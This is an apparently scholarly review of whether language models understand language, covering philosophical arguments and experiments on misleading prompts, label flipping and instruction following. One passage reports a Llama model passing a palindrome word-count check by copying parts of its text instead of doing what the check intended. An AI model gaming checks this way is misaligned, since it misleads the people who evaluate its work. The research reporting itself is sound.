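If P means "true" and Q means "false", then ∗ is "and", because the result is true only when both inputs are. But if P means "false" and Q means "true", the same four rules describe "or". Someone who knew every relation in the system could not tell whether ∗ meant "and" or "or".

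Logical words are supposed to be the easiest case for the theory. "And" refers to no object, and its role seems to consist of a few rules of inference. One may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and either part from "A and B". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that even a model's "and" has meaning. On its account of the theory, a word gets its meaning from the role that the associated concept plays in someone's reasoning or in guiding her actions, so producing "and" in the right places is not enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) is more favorable to machine understanding but agrees that relations between words are not enough on their own. Rules for using "cat", for example, must connect at some point with perceiving cats and acting on what one perceives.

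An anchor can be small, however. In the example from logic, one extra fact, that P means "true", settles what all the other symbols mean. Patel and Pavlick (2021) found something comparable in language models. After a few examples that linked words to real values, the models could match the rest of their structure to the real one. Piantadosi and Hill take this to mean that the models already had the right relations. Bender and Koller can answer that the examples supplied what text had left out. Both points can be true, because text may mostly fix meanings without fixing them completely.

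Researchers have proposed other anchors that do not require new data. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Another proposed anchor is training itself. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that training selects a model's internal states for what they do, which can give a state the function of representing a particular thing. The state can then be wrong, as when a pattern whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge is active while the model describes its own physical form. A critic may reply that training selected the pattern because it helped predict the word "bridge", so its function concerns the word rather than the bridge. The two functions are hard to separate in a model that has handled only text.

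Ellie Pavlick proposed in 2023 that researchers stop trying to settle this question by thought experiment. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise her position, researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

### Understanding in grades

Beckmann and Queloz follow this advice and conclude that "does it understand?" is too coarse a question. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model connects.

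Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as when one internal pattern responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and in some cases tracks a situation as it changes. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a rule that generates them, as when a model has found a method of adding rather than memorised the answers to many sums. Beckmann and Queloz think interpretability research, which examines models' internal workings, has found examples of all three. A later section covers the causal evidence.

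Beckmann and Queloz caution that finding a sophisticated mechanism in a model does not show that the model uses it everywhere, because training leaves a model with many mechanisms that run side by side. For example, when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", two pathways contribute to the answer. One responds to words like "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, including football. The other responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. The first is close to what critics mean by word association, and the second looks like knowledge of a fact. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary drastically in expertise and mostly work alone.

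People also use rough rules of thumb, but Beckmann and Queloz say that people can notice a bad one, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. In a model, many poor mechanisms can together outweigh a good one. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think models may understand some things without deserving the trust given to a person who understands them. A model's good answers to a hundred questions do not show which mechanism will determine its answer to the next.

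They also describe a further ability, which they call fluid understanding, of working out a new principle on the spot when training has not supplied it. They judged models weaker at this in tests with unfamiliar visual puzzles. AI systems have since produced new mathematical results, which a later section discusses as evidence about how models handle new inputs.

The graded view explains why both camps can point to good evidence, since a single model can use a shortcut on one task and a principle on another. But the view depends on how one defines understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience, or an intention to communicate, can accept every finding and still think the grades measure something else.

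### A different kind of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest that models may differ from people in kind as well as degree. They describe human understanding as a drive towards compact causal models that need little data. For example, Ptolemy predicted planetary motion with a complicated system of circles on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from gravity. Language models instead absorb correlations on a scale that no person could. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call those correlations "spurious", or the resulting solutions shortcuts, if they support reliable predictions. It might be better to speak of a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

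This proposal could become unfalsifiable if every success counts as some kind of understanding and every odd failure counts as a sign that the kind is different. However, Mitchell and Krakauer do make one testable prediction. They expect large statistical models to do best where there is a lot of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where data are scarce and causes are clear. Much of their evidence that models lacked humanlike concepts came from systems such as BERT and GPT-3, so that part of their paper is out of date.

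Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes a related distinction between functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and human understanding. He thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding but no human understanding. Like The Argument, he objects that "stochastic parrot" describes pre-training rather than the finished products. He also thinks people who say models think like humans mistake skill at tasks for beliefs and intentions.

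One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a system in which a language model can query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This result is a good reason to evaluate the whole system instead of the prediction objective alone. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because much of the improvement may come from being able to look up the answers.

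### Competence, performance and tests made for people

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. They cannot observe competence directly, so they ask people to judge sentences and infer competence from the judgements. This inference relies on assumptions about people that may not hold for models. In *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) argue that researchers make an unlicensed generalisation when they assume that success at a task indicates the same broader ability in a model that it may indicate in people.

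Callegari and Simonsen (2026) go further in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, arguing that models do not have competence in the human sense because they acquire language by different means. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but watching an aeroplane does not show how a bird flaps its wings. They still consider tests of what a model does useful, but argue that researchers should not draw the same kind of conclusion from a model's score on a test designed to reveal human competence.

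T0++'s score with the grammar prompt shows the danger, because a person who scored that high would almost certainly have known the task was about implication.

If the warning against inferring competence from good scores on human tests is right, it also applies to bad scores, so the tree diagrams and "glart" sentences are much weaker evidence that models lack competence. Lupyan could also accept the comparison with aeroplanes, since aeroplanes do fly. The comparison counts against the claim that models use language the way people do, which is a stronger claim than his. And different ways of learning can lead to similar results, so a model's internal states are a better guide than its training history to whether it has something like human competence.

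### How opinion divides

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had recently published in the field. Of these, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had images or other kinds of data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how much a model understands, so some of those who believed a model could learn to understand language from text alone must have doubted that such tests could measure its understanding.

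The even split depends partly on who answered. In the United States, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the field's main association. The survey also didn't define "understand", so two people with the same view of the facts could have given opposite answers.

A later poll suggests less scepticism. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. When given a list of abilities and asked to tick those that current models lack, only 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change since 2022, but the evidence for a change is weak. The earlier question was about what is possible in principle, and leaving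 an ability unticked does not necessarily mean believing that models have it. For example, 47% did not tick "embodiment", although chatbots like ChatGPT have no body. Only 29% agreed that current models are intelligent, so many researchers seem to treat understanding language and being intelligent as separate. Neither poll covers the models of 2026.

### Where the views make different predictions

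Whatever the answers to the philosophical questions, the views also lead to different expectations about what models do:

- Does a model act on what its instructions say? If it can use language in Lupyan's sense, an irrelevant or misleading instruction should change its answers. If it only recognises a familiar kind of task, it should carry on regardless, as T0++ did.
- Do its correct answers survive when researchers remove accidental cues from the test? Bender and her co-authors expect scores to collapse. Futrell and Mahowald expect today's models to depend on such cues much less than earlier ones did.
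- When familiar associations point to one answer and the meaning of the sentence to another, which wins? Beckmann and Queloz's account implies that the winner will vary from task to task within the same model.
- Do a model's internal states track the things a text describes, and do those states cause its answers? The conceptual-role and graded views need both to be true. A model that had learned only which words follow which would have no such states.
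- Does accuracy carry over to new inputs? Mitchell and Krakauer's view predicts that models will struggle most where little relevant text exists and a person would reason from causes.

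## Do models do what an instruction says?

Researchers can check whether a model acts on an instruction by keeping the questions fixed and rewriting only the text around them. T0++ scored 78% with the grammar question in one such experiment, which also tested many other prompts and models.

### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompt templates for NLI. They finished the templates before testing any, so they could not keep rewording one until it gave the result they expected. The templates fall into five categories, depending on what stands between the premise and the hypothesis:

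| Category | Example of the text in between | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" | NLI |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | A related task |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" | An unrelated task |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | Nothing |
| Null | (no text) | Nothing |

They reasoned that a person who understands a clear instruction for an easy task will do better than someone who gets a misleading question, an unrelated remark or no text at all. Taking a misleading question literally would produce many wrong answers. In one set of 30 training pairs, the premise implied the hypothesis in 17, but only one pair was a true paraphrase. Someone who was asked whether each pair was a paraphrase and answered literally would have matched the NLI label on just 14 of the 30, by saying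 "no" to the 13 non-implications and "yes" to the paraphrase.

Webson and Pavlick combined the templates with 13 pairs of target words to make more than 390 prompts. The models they tested ranged from ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They also tested several intermediate sizes of T5 and of T0, its instruction-tuned version. T0++ is a variant of T0 trained on more datasets. They gave the models between 0 and 256 labelled examples, but tested the largest ones at only a few of these settings.

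Given labelled examples, every model learned just as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones, however many examples it had. Results with misleading templates varied by model. T0 did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, while ALBERT and a mid-sized T5 did worse. GPT-3 did about as well with either kind as with instructive templates. If the models had been following the instructions, a question close to NLI should have hurt performance less than one about sports news, but there was no such pattern overall.

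The models generally did much worse with null templates, which add no text between the sentences, so they weren't simply skipping the text in the other templates. Having some text there helped, but it mattered little whether it described the task or made an unrelated complaint about zoning. Some null templates did eventually work. When ALBERT had to fill in its answer between the premise and the hypothesis, it learned nearly as fast as with an average instruction once it had seen 32 examples.

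Without examples, most of the models scored barely above chance, so their scores cannot show whether they misread the instruction or were just bad at NLI. The zero-shot evidence therefore comes from the T0 family. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with instructive templates than with misleading ones of either kind. T0++ was the only model in the study that scored significantly higher with instructive templates than with each of the other four categories. Tuning on more datasets may therefore have made it more responsive to instructions. But it still scored much better than it should have with some individual templates, including 72% when the instruction was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson and Pavlick wrote that it was difficult to imagine a person doing the same.

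### The effect of target words

Webson and Pavlick also kept the template fixed and changed the target words. They compared "yes" and "no" with pairs of similar meaning (such as "agree" and "disagree"), arbitrary pairs (such as "cat" and "dog"), and "yes" and "no" reversed. The choice of target words affected accuracy much more than the choice of template. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points higher for "yes" and "no" than for the reversed pair.

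This result partly supports the view that models are sensitive to meaning. A model with no prior information about the word "yes" would learn the reversed pairing as easily as the normal one. But the models were more sensitive to these particular words than to the idea of agreement. They also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples.

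The target words could even matter more than the task description. T0 often learned NLI faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". A person would find the second prompt easier, since they would only have to say "cat" when the hypothesis follows and "dog" when it doesn't. With many of the arbitrary pairs, models struggled to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick compare this with an earlier experiment in which adults who had to learn an arbitrary link between shapes and quantities reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials, without verbal instructions.

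### What people do with the same prompts

The argument that models do not use instructions as people do depends on how people use them, which both researchers assumed rather than tested in the first study. They and two colleagues later tested those assumptions in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They gave lightly edited versions of the templates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They collected 597 responses and excluded 93 people who had answered implausibly fast.

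Each participant answered one test item with "yes" or "no", then answered four control items, and got no feedback. Because the test item came first, participants could not use earlier items to work out what the experimenters wanted. The study used 194 test items, built from 22 templates.

In the first study, a misleading question and NLI could happen to have the same answer. Webson and colleagues made a diagnostic test by hand-picking misleading items for which the two tasks always had opposite answers. In one, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The template asks whether the passage has lots of similar words to the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck." The answer is "yes", but the passage does not imply the sentence, so the NLI answer is "no".

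People followed the misleading instructions, but most of the models did not. The clearest case was a template that asked whether the passage had the same meaning as the sentence after it. In these items the passage implied the sentence, but the sentence covered only a side point, so the literal answer was "no" and the NLI answer was "yes". People always gave the literal answer, so they scored 0 when graded on NLI. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1 because they gave the NLI answer every time. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, each scored 0.6, giving the NLI answer on three of the five items.

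Despite its result on that template, GPT-4 followed the stated task more often than the other models across all the misleading templates, although its behaviour varied a lot between them. OpenAI had published little about how it trained the model, so Webson and colleagues could not tell what made the difference.

The assumption about irrelevant text was wrong. People who saw two sentences separated by a stray remark mostly judged whether the second followed from the first, just as the models did. When the remark was the complaint about Middle English, people scored 79% and the models between 67% and 83%. The human score was higher than the 72% that had seemed implausible for a person, though the new items were also easier. NLI may be an unusually natural guess when someone sees a passage followed by a short claim with a question mark, and Webson and colleagues accept that people might not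 fall back on other tasks so readily.

A small pilot with undergraduates also raises doubts about the original few-shot results. Each student answered 32 items with the same instruction, and some learned after each item whether their answer was correct as NLI. One student first judged paraphrases, as instructed, then switched to judging whether the sentence was true given the passage, because the feedback rewarded that. The few-shot models in the first study had received the same kind of correction, so a model that learns NLI despite an instruction about paraphrase may be doing what a sensible person would do.

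Students who judged grammar without feedback also changed their approach. Nearly every sentence was grammatical, so one student began to wonder whether "grammatically correct" also meant supported by the passage. T0++ could not have reasoned this way in the zero-shot test, because it saw each item separately and could not notice that the answer was always "yes". The zero-shot results with misleading instructions are therefore the strongest part of the original case.

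### Asking for the wrong answer

A more recent experiment uses instructions that leave little room to guess that the user meant something else. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models ordinary questions in two versions. One asked for the usual answer. The other asked for an incorrect option on a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment (positive or negative), or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction.

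They measured how often a model gives the usual answer anyway, counting only the questions it can answer:

failure rate = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the normal instruction)

"Correctly" always refers to the ordinary answer, so a model that answers correctly under the unusual instruction has failed to follow it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 reading questions right when asked normally, and still chooses the right option on 60 of those 80 when told to choose a wrong one. Its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. The formula leaves out the other 20 questions because a wrong choice on those might just mean that the model doesn't know the answer.

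Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table shows their results on RACE-Middle (reading questions for middle-school students) and MultiArith (arithmetic word problems).

| Parameters | RACE-Middle: normal accuracy | RACE-Middle: failure rate | MultiArith: normal accuracy | MultiArith: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
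| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 78.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 97.0% | 17.7% |

The two smallest models could do the reading task well but almost never stopped doing it when told to. A test of normal accuracy alone would not have shown this. The largest model nearly always complied, with a failure rate of 4.2%. Picking one of the four options at random would fail about 25% of the time, so the model was identifying the right answer and avoiding it. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate of 25.1% is harder to interpret, because random choice would produce about the same rate.

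On MultiArith, the failure rate rose again for the largest model, which gave the undoubled answer to more than a sixth of the problems it could solve. Its failure rates on two other sets of arithmetic problems were 5.6% and 1.4%, so the rise is not a general trend. The MultiArith figures for the smallest models are unreliable, because the 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems and any number other than the undoubled answer counts as compliance, even if it isn't twice that answer.

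Wording mattered a lot for models of intermediate size. On a set of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A spread that large means the model almost always obeyed one wording and usually ignored another. All three wordings asked for the opposite sentiment, so a model that reliably understood the request should have responded to them similarly.

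Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models. They also switched off the models' option to write out intermediate steps, so their results may understate what these models can do when they reason first.

### A, 1 or I

Models can have trouble with an instruction even when it doesn't conflict with the task. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested whether models could follow a single simple instruction about how to label an answer. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and labelled the options A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. The instruction told the model to reply with only the letter, number or Roman numeral. The questions and options were otherwise identical.

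Across 20 instruction-tuned open models, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Ten models scored below chance with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals. Its accuracy with numbers shows that it could answer many of the questions, so the drop came from how it reported its answers.

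In many of the errors, the model answered with an ordinary number when the instruction asked for a letter or Roman numeral. On a harder version of the exam, the models used a permitted label 99% of the time when the labels were numbers, but only 51% of the time when they were letters. Lim and Lim suggest that the models have a bias towards ordinary numbers. The bias probably comes from pre-training, since instruction-tuned models were more accurate than their untuned versions in nine of ten comparisons, but had a smaller gap between label formats in only five.

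They also removed the text of the options and left only the labels. The models then needed no knowledge, and choosing any permitted label would have scored about 25% by chance. When the labels were letters, the models averaged 13.9%, so they often failed to give a permitted letter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help significantly.

Yet the models did use the instruction, and they relied on it most where their usual habits were least helpful. When Lim and Lim removed it from the original questions, average accuracy fell by 10.8 points with Roman numerals, compared with 1.9 points with numbers.

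Some of the failures may be less serious than they look. Lim and Lim accepted only the exact symbol, so "A. Bladder" would count as wrong even if A was correct. They also ran compressed versions of the models to save memory, and left out proprietary models, which tend to follow instructions better.

### Current frontier models

The most capable models do much better on instructions that go against habit, though they differ widely. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) reversed the conventions that instruction tuning usually teaches, asking, for example, for code without comments or sentences with a set number of typos. In one type of task, a model had to answer a list of easy questions and get a specified number wrong.

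On the English version of this task, Claude 4 Opus with reasoning scored 90%, GPT-5 75%, GPT-4.1 31% and DeepSeek-V3.1 0%. Giving a wrong answer to an easy question takes almost no skill, so the low scores probably don't reflect a lack of ability. Reasoning models generally did better. The reasoning version of one large Qwen3 model scored 58%, and the non-reasoning version scored 22%. But OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 33%.

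Those models are now more than a year old. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on newer ones in *ICLWorld*. They gave AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software or robots, the same goal under three different rules. For example, an agent might have to rewrite the same notice in one of three letter cases. Since each rule requires different behaviour, an agent that relies on a fixed habit can satisfy at most one of them.

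On 37 computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 5.4% of the time when it had only the goal and 67.6% when it also had a written rule. Liu and colleagues then tested it on three versions of each task, each with a different rule shown in a video demonstration. It succeeded on 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the tasks under the individual rules, and on 37.8% under all three. A model acting from habit would not have succeeded under all three rules on any task. In 2021, by contrast, most models learned practically as well with an irrelevant instruction as with a proper one.

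Liu and colleagues also asked the agents a multiple-choice question about the rule before they started work. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly 97.3% of the time but succeeded in only 57.7% of the corresponding runs. On robot tasks the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Recognising the right rule among several options is easier than inferring it unaided, so these scores may overstate the model's understanding. Still, it often failed after identifying what it was supposed to do.

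Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, studied instructions about how to carry out a task. They built simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail and Slack, and gave twelve models tasks to complete with them. In their illustrative example, a user asks the agent to reply to her husband's email and suggest a different time for dinner. A standing instruction tells the agent to text him afterwards, asking him to check his email. The agent could write the email correctly and still fail to send the text.

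In 30.6% of the failed attempts at tasks with such instructions, the agent similarly completed the errand but broke an instruction. This figure doesn't measure how often models disobey in ordinary use, because the test was deliberately built with instructions that made a strong model fail. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the requirements about when to ask for clarification or proceed without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories of instruction.

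Yang and colleagues also set tasks in which the agent needed information that only the user had. In the prompt, they told agents to search the apps first and ask the user for anything missing. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of its attempts, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only 47.7%.

Long lists of requirements remain difficult. Frontier models score close to the maximum on IFEval, a widely used test with checkable instructions such as a word limit. But in *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads several requirements over a conversation, the best of 14 models met all of them on only 48.4% of tasks. Extra requirements interfere with each other more in some models than in others. *LIFT* (2026) measured compliance with one requirement as others filled more of the rest of the document. Performance fell by 5.5% with each step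 for GPT-5 nano, a small model, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and almost nothing for Kimi K3.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives an example of a model scoring low despite a good grasp of the request. Claude 4.7 had to write a text in which the word counts of successive parts read the same forwards and backwards. Its reasoning described the structure correctly, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. A Llama model satisfied the rule by copying parts of its text, which guaranteed matching counts. Llama's text passed the check, although Claude's was probably closer to what a user would have wanted.

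### Why a model might not comply

A model that gives the usual answer when told not to may not have understood the instruction. It may also have understood but still followed a learned tendency to give the usual answer, or inferred that the user wanted that answer anyway.

The first explanation fits the older and smaller models best. The small T0 did as well with misleading questions as with proper ones, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model kept choosing the right option when asked for a wrong one, however the request was worded. Webson and colleagues also cite work in which models of T0's generation learned well from examples with wrong labels and could not follow negated instructions. But a model that had understood the instruction would behave the same way if its habit were strong enough. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their failure rate shows when models fail to comply but does not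 explain why they fail.

When a model follows an instruction on some questions but not others, habit is a better explanation than an inability to interpret the instruction. The largest Qwen3.5 model usually stopped giving the ordinary answer when told to double it, so it was very likely able to interpret the request. Its lapses look more like the competition between mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe, in which a familiar response sometimes outweighs a better one. The stray numerals in Lim and Lim's experiment also suggest habit.

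If habit is the problem, a model should do better when it can reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, did better with its reasoning switched on than with it off. Comparing two modes of one model gives stronger evidence than comparing two separately trained versions. The result does not rule out the first explanation, though, since reasoning might also help a model work out what an instruction means.

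Habit explains less of the gap in ICLWorld. Operating a robot arm through a screen requires a long series of precise movements, so an agent can know the rule, try to follow it and still drop the object. Blaming habit would require evidence that the failed attempts followed the model's usual way of doing the task.

The idea that models make a sensible guess about what the user wants explains their responses to irrelevant text well, because people make the same guess. It explains their responses to misleading questions less well, because people answered those as asked. It can hardly explain their failures on the arithmetic problems, since a user who asks for twice the answer has no obvious reason to want the original number.

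Sometimes, though, it is a mistake to follow the prompt literally. Another task in Inverse IFEval describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks for their total output over 20 days. The correct answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519, so a helpful reply would point out that none of them is right. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning scored only 30% on the English questions of this type, although it had scored 90% when instructed to answer wrongly on purpose.

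## Do models use the examples and definitions in a prompt?

A prompt can demonstrate a task as well as describe it. Someone who wants to sort film reviews might show the model a few reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. This is few-shot prompting, which researchers also call in-context learning. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and usually raises accuracy. The obvious explanation is that the model learns from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. If so, wrong labels should greatly reduce accuracy.

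### Examples with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, NLI and multiple-choice questions. Their prompts normally contained 16 examples. They compared prompts with correct labels, prompts with no examples, and prompts in which they replaced each label with a random one from the same set, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative".

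They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and got answers from each in two ways. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability given the input, P(label | input), while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable, P(input | label). To save money, they ran the two largest models on only six datasets.

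Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training in learning from examples, lost less than 1 point.

With two possible labels, about half of random labels are right by chance, so they are uninformative rather than misleading. Min and colleagues also ran a smaller but more informative test in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of examples when answering multiple-choice questions. It lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks but still did significantly better than with no examples.

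The examples must then have supplied something other than the link between inputs and labels. To find out what, Min and colleagues changed other features of the prompt:

- **Inputs.** They replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source. In most of the setups they tried, scores fell by 3 to 16 points.
- **Set of labels.** They replaced the labels with random English words. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by no more than 2 with the channel method, which does not require the model to produce a label.
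- **Format.** They listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs. The examples then helped little or not at all.

The examples therefore seem to show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible, and that an answer should follow each input. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit on classification tasks even when the examples paired random sentences with random labels from the right set.

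Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned the tasks in pre-training, and that the examples helped them recognise which task to do. They suspected that instructions work much the same way, and cited Webson and Pavlick's results with misleading instructions as partial support.

This result counts against the idea that models learn a task from its examples, but it is weaker evidence that they do not understand the prompt. A model can sort reviews correctly despite wrong labels only if it already connects the word "positive" with favourable reviews. A person who saw a few rave reviews marked "negative" might also assume the labels were mistakes and keep sorting correctly. A better test is whether a model can adopt an unfamiliar labelling when the examples use it consistently.

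### When the labels do matter

The small average loss hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published the same year, examined 17 classification datasets one by one. On a hate-speech dataset, it found that GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher with correct labels than when every label was wrong. A gap of 80 points means GPT-J was right on at most 20% of the items with the wrong labels, so it was clearly using the labels.

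The researchers measured this sensitivity by fitting a straight line:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here s is the percentage of examples with correct labels, y is the model's accuracy, and β₁ is the sensitivity. In the paper's setup, the sensitivity averaged 0.309, so making another 10% of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero on some datasets to 0.815 on hate speech.

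The models did little better than guessing on most of the datasets that showed low sensitivity to labels. A guessing model has no accuracy to lose, so including these datasets makes labels look less important than they are. The channel method also reduced sensitivity. Min and colleagues had themselves noted a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentences from financial news.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a clearer test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed all the labels in the examples but left the correct answers to the test items unchanged. A model that ignores the examples keeps its normal score, while one that follows them gets most items "wrong" and scores below 50%. For example, a model that normally scores 80% would score 20% if it followed the reversed labels perfectly.

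The smaller models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the reversed meanings. Reversed examples could push GPT-3's accuracy down to chance but not below, which suggests that they weakened the usual meanings without replacing them.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while large models did almost as well. On Recognizing Textual Entailment, the dataset that contains the item about weapons in Iraq, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored above 80% with eight examples per label, while two earlier or smaller models in the same family scored close to chance. To do this, code-davinci-002 had to learn from the examples that, say, "foo" meant "implies". Webson and Pavlick's models had struggled to learn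 a similar pairing with "cat" and "dog".

A model that learns what "foo" means may already know the difference between good and bad reviews and need only a new name for it. Min and colleagues' suggestion that examples cannot teach a distinction that is new to the model could therefore still be right. But the largest models could also do linear classification, a task where they sort points by which side of a boundary they fall on and familiar word meanings don't help.

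Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at learning new labels but also more likely to keep the usual meanings of familiar ones. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest model size. But it could not follow reversed labels. Following them would have pushed its accuracy below chance, and it never fell clearly below that level, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%.

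Like OpenAI's and Google's models, some open models are sensitive to labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, at least on tasks they could do in the first place.

All these models are now old. In the more recent ICLWorld experiments, GPT-6 Astra sometimes followed video demonstrations of three different ways to do the same task, so current models can take a rule from an example even when the task can be done in other ways.

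### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A prompt can also change the rules of a task in words. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, which has no digit 9, the same sum is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. Anyone who understands addition as a procedure can do both, but someone who has mostly memorised sums will be much better at addition in base ten.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build altered versions of 11 tasks. They changed background conditions, such as the number base, but kept the general procedure for each task the same. In one task, models had to write or run programs in "ThonPy", an imaginary language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Other tasks swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, or changed the tuning of one or two guitar strings.

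A model might fail such a task because it has missed the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added easier questions to check for this. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base nine, 10 comes after 8, so a model that answers 9 has missed the rule.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4 did worse on the altered tasks even when it wrote out its steps before answering. The researchers concluded that the models had some general ability to do the tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

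Recitation alone would have left the models at chance, so the drop does not show that they merely recited answers. People have practised base ten since childhood and would probably also make more mistakes in base nine, so the drop does not clearly separate the models from people either. The models may also have seen a little text about each of the altered conditions, though far less than about the ordinary versions. Some programming languages, such as MATLAB, count from 1, and the new chess position occurs in a real variant of the game.

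### Words with new definitions

Models from 2023 had little or none of the training in step-by-step reasoning that later models received. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They wrote 30 short problems about logic and digital circuits. Some redefined a familiar symbol or component. Others left out necessary information or contained a contradiction.

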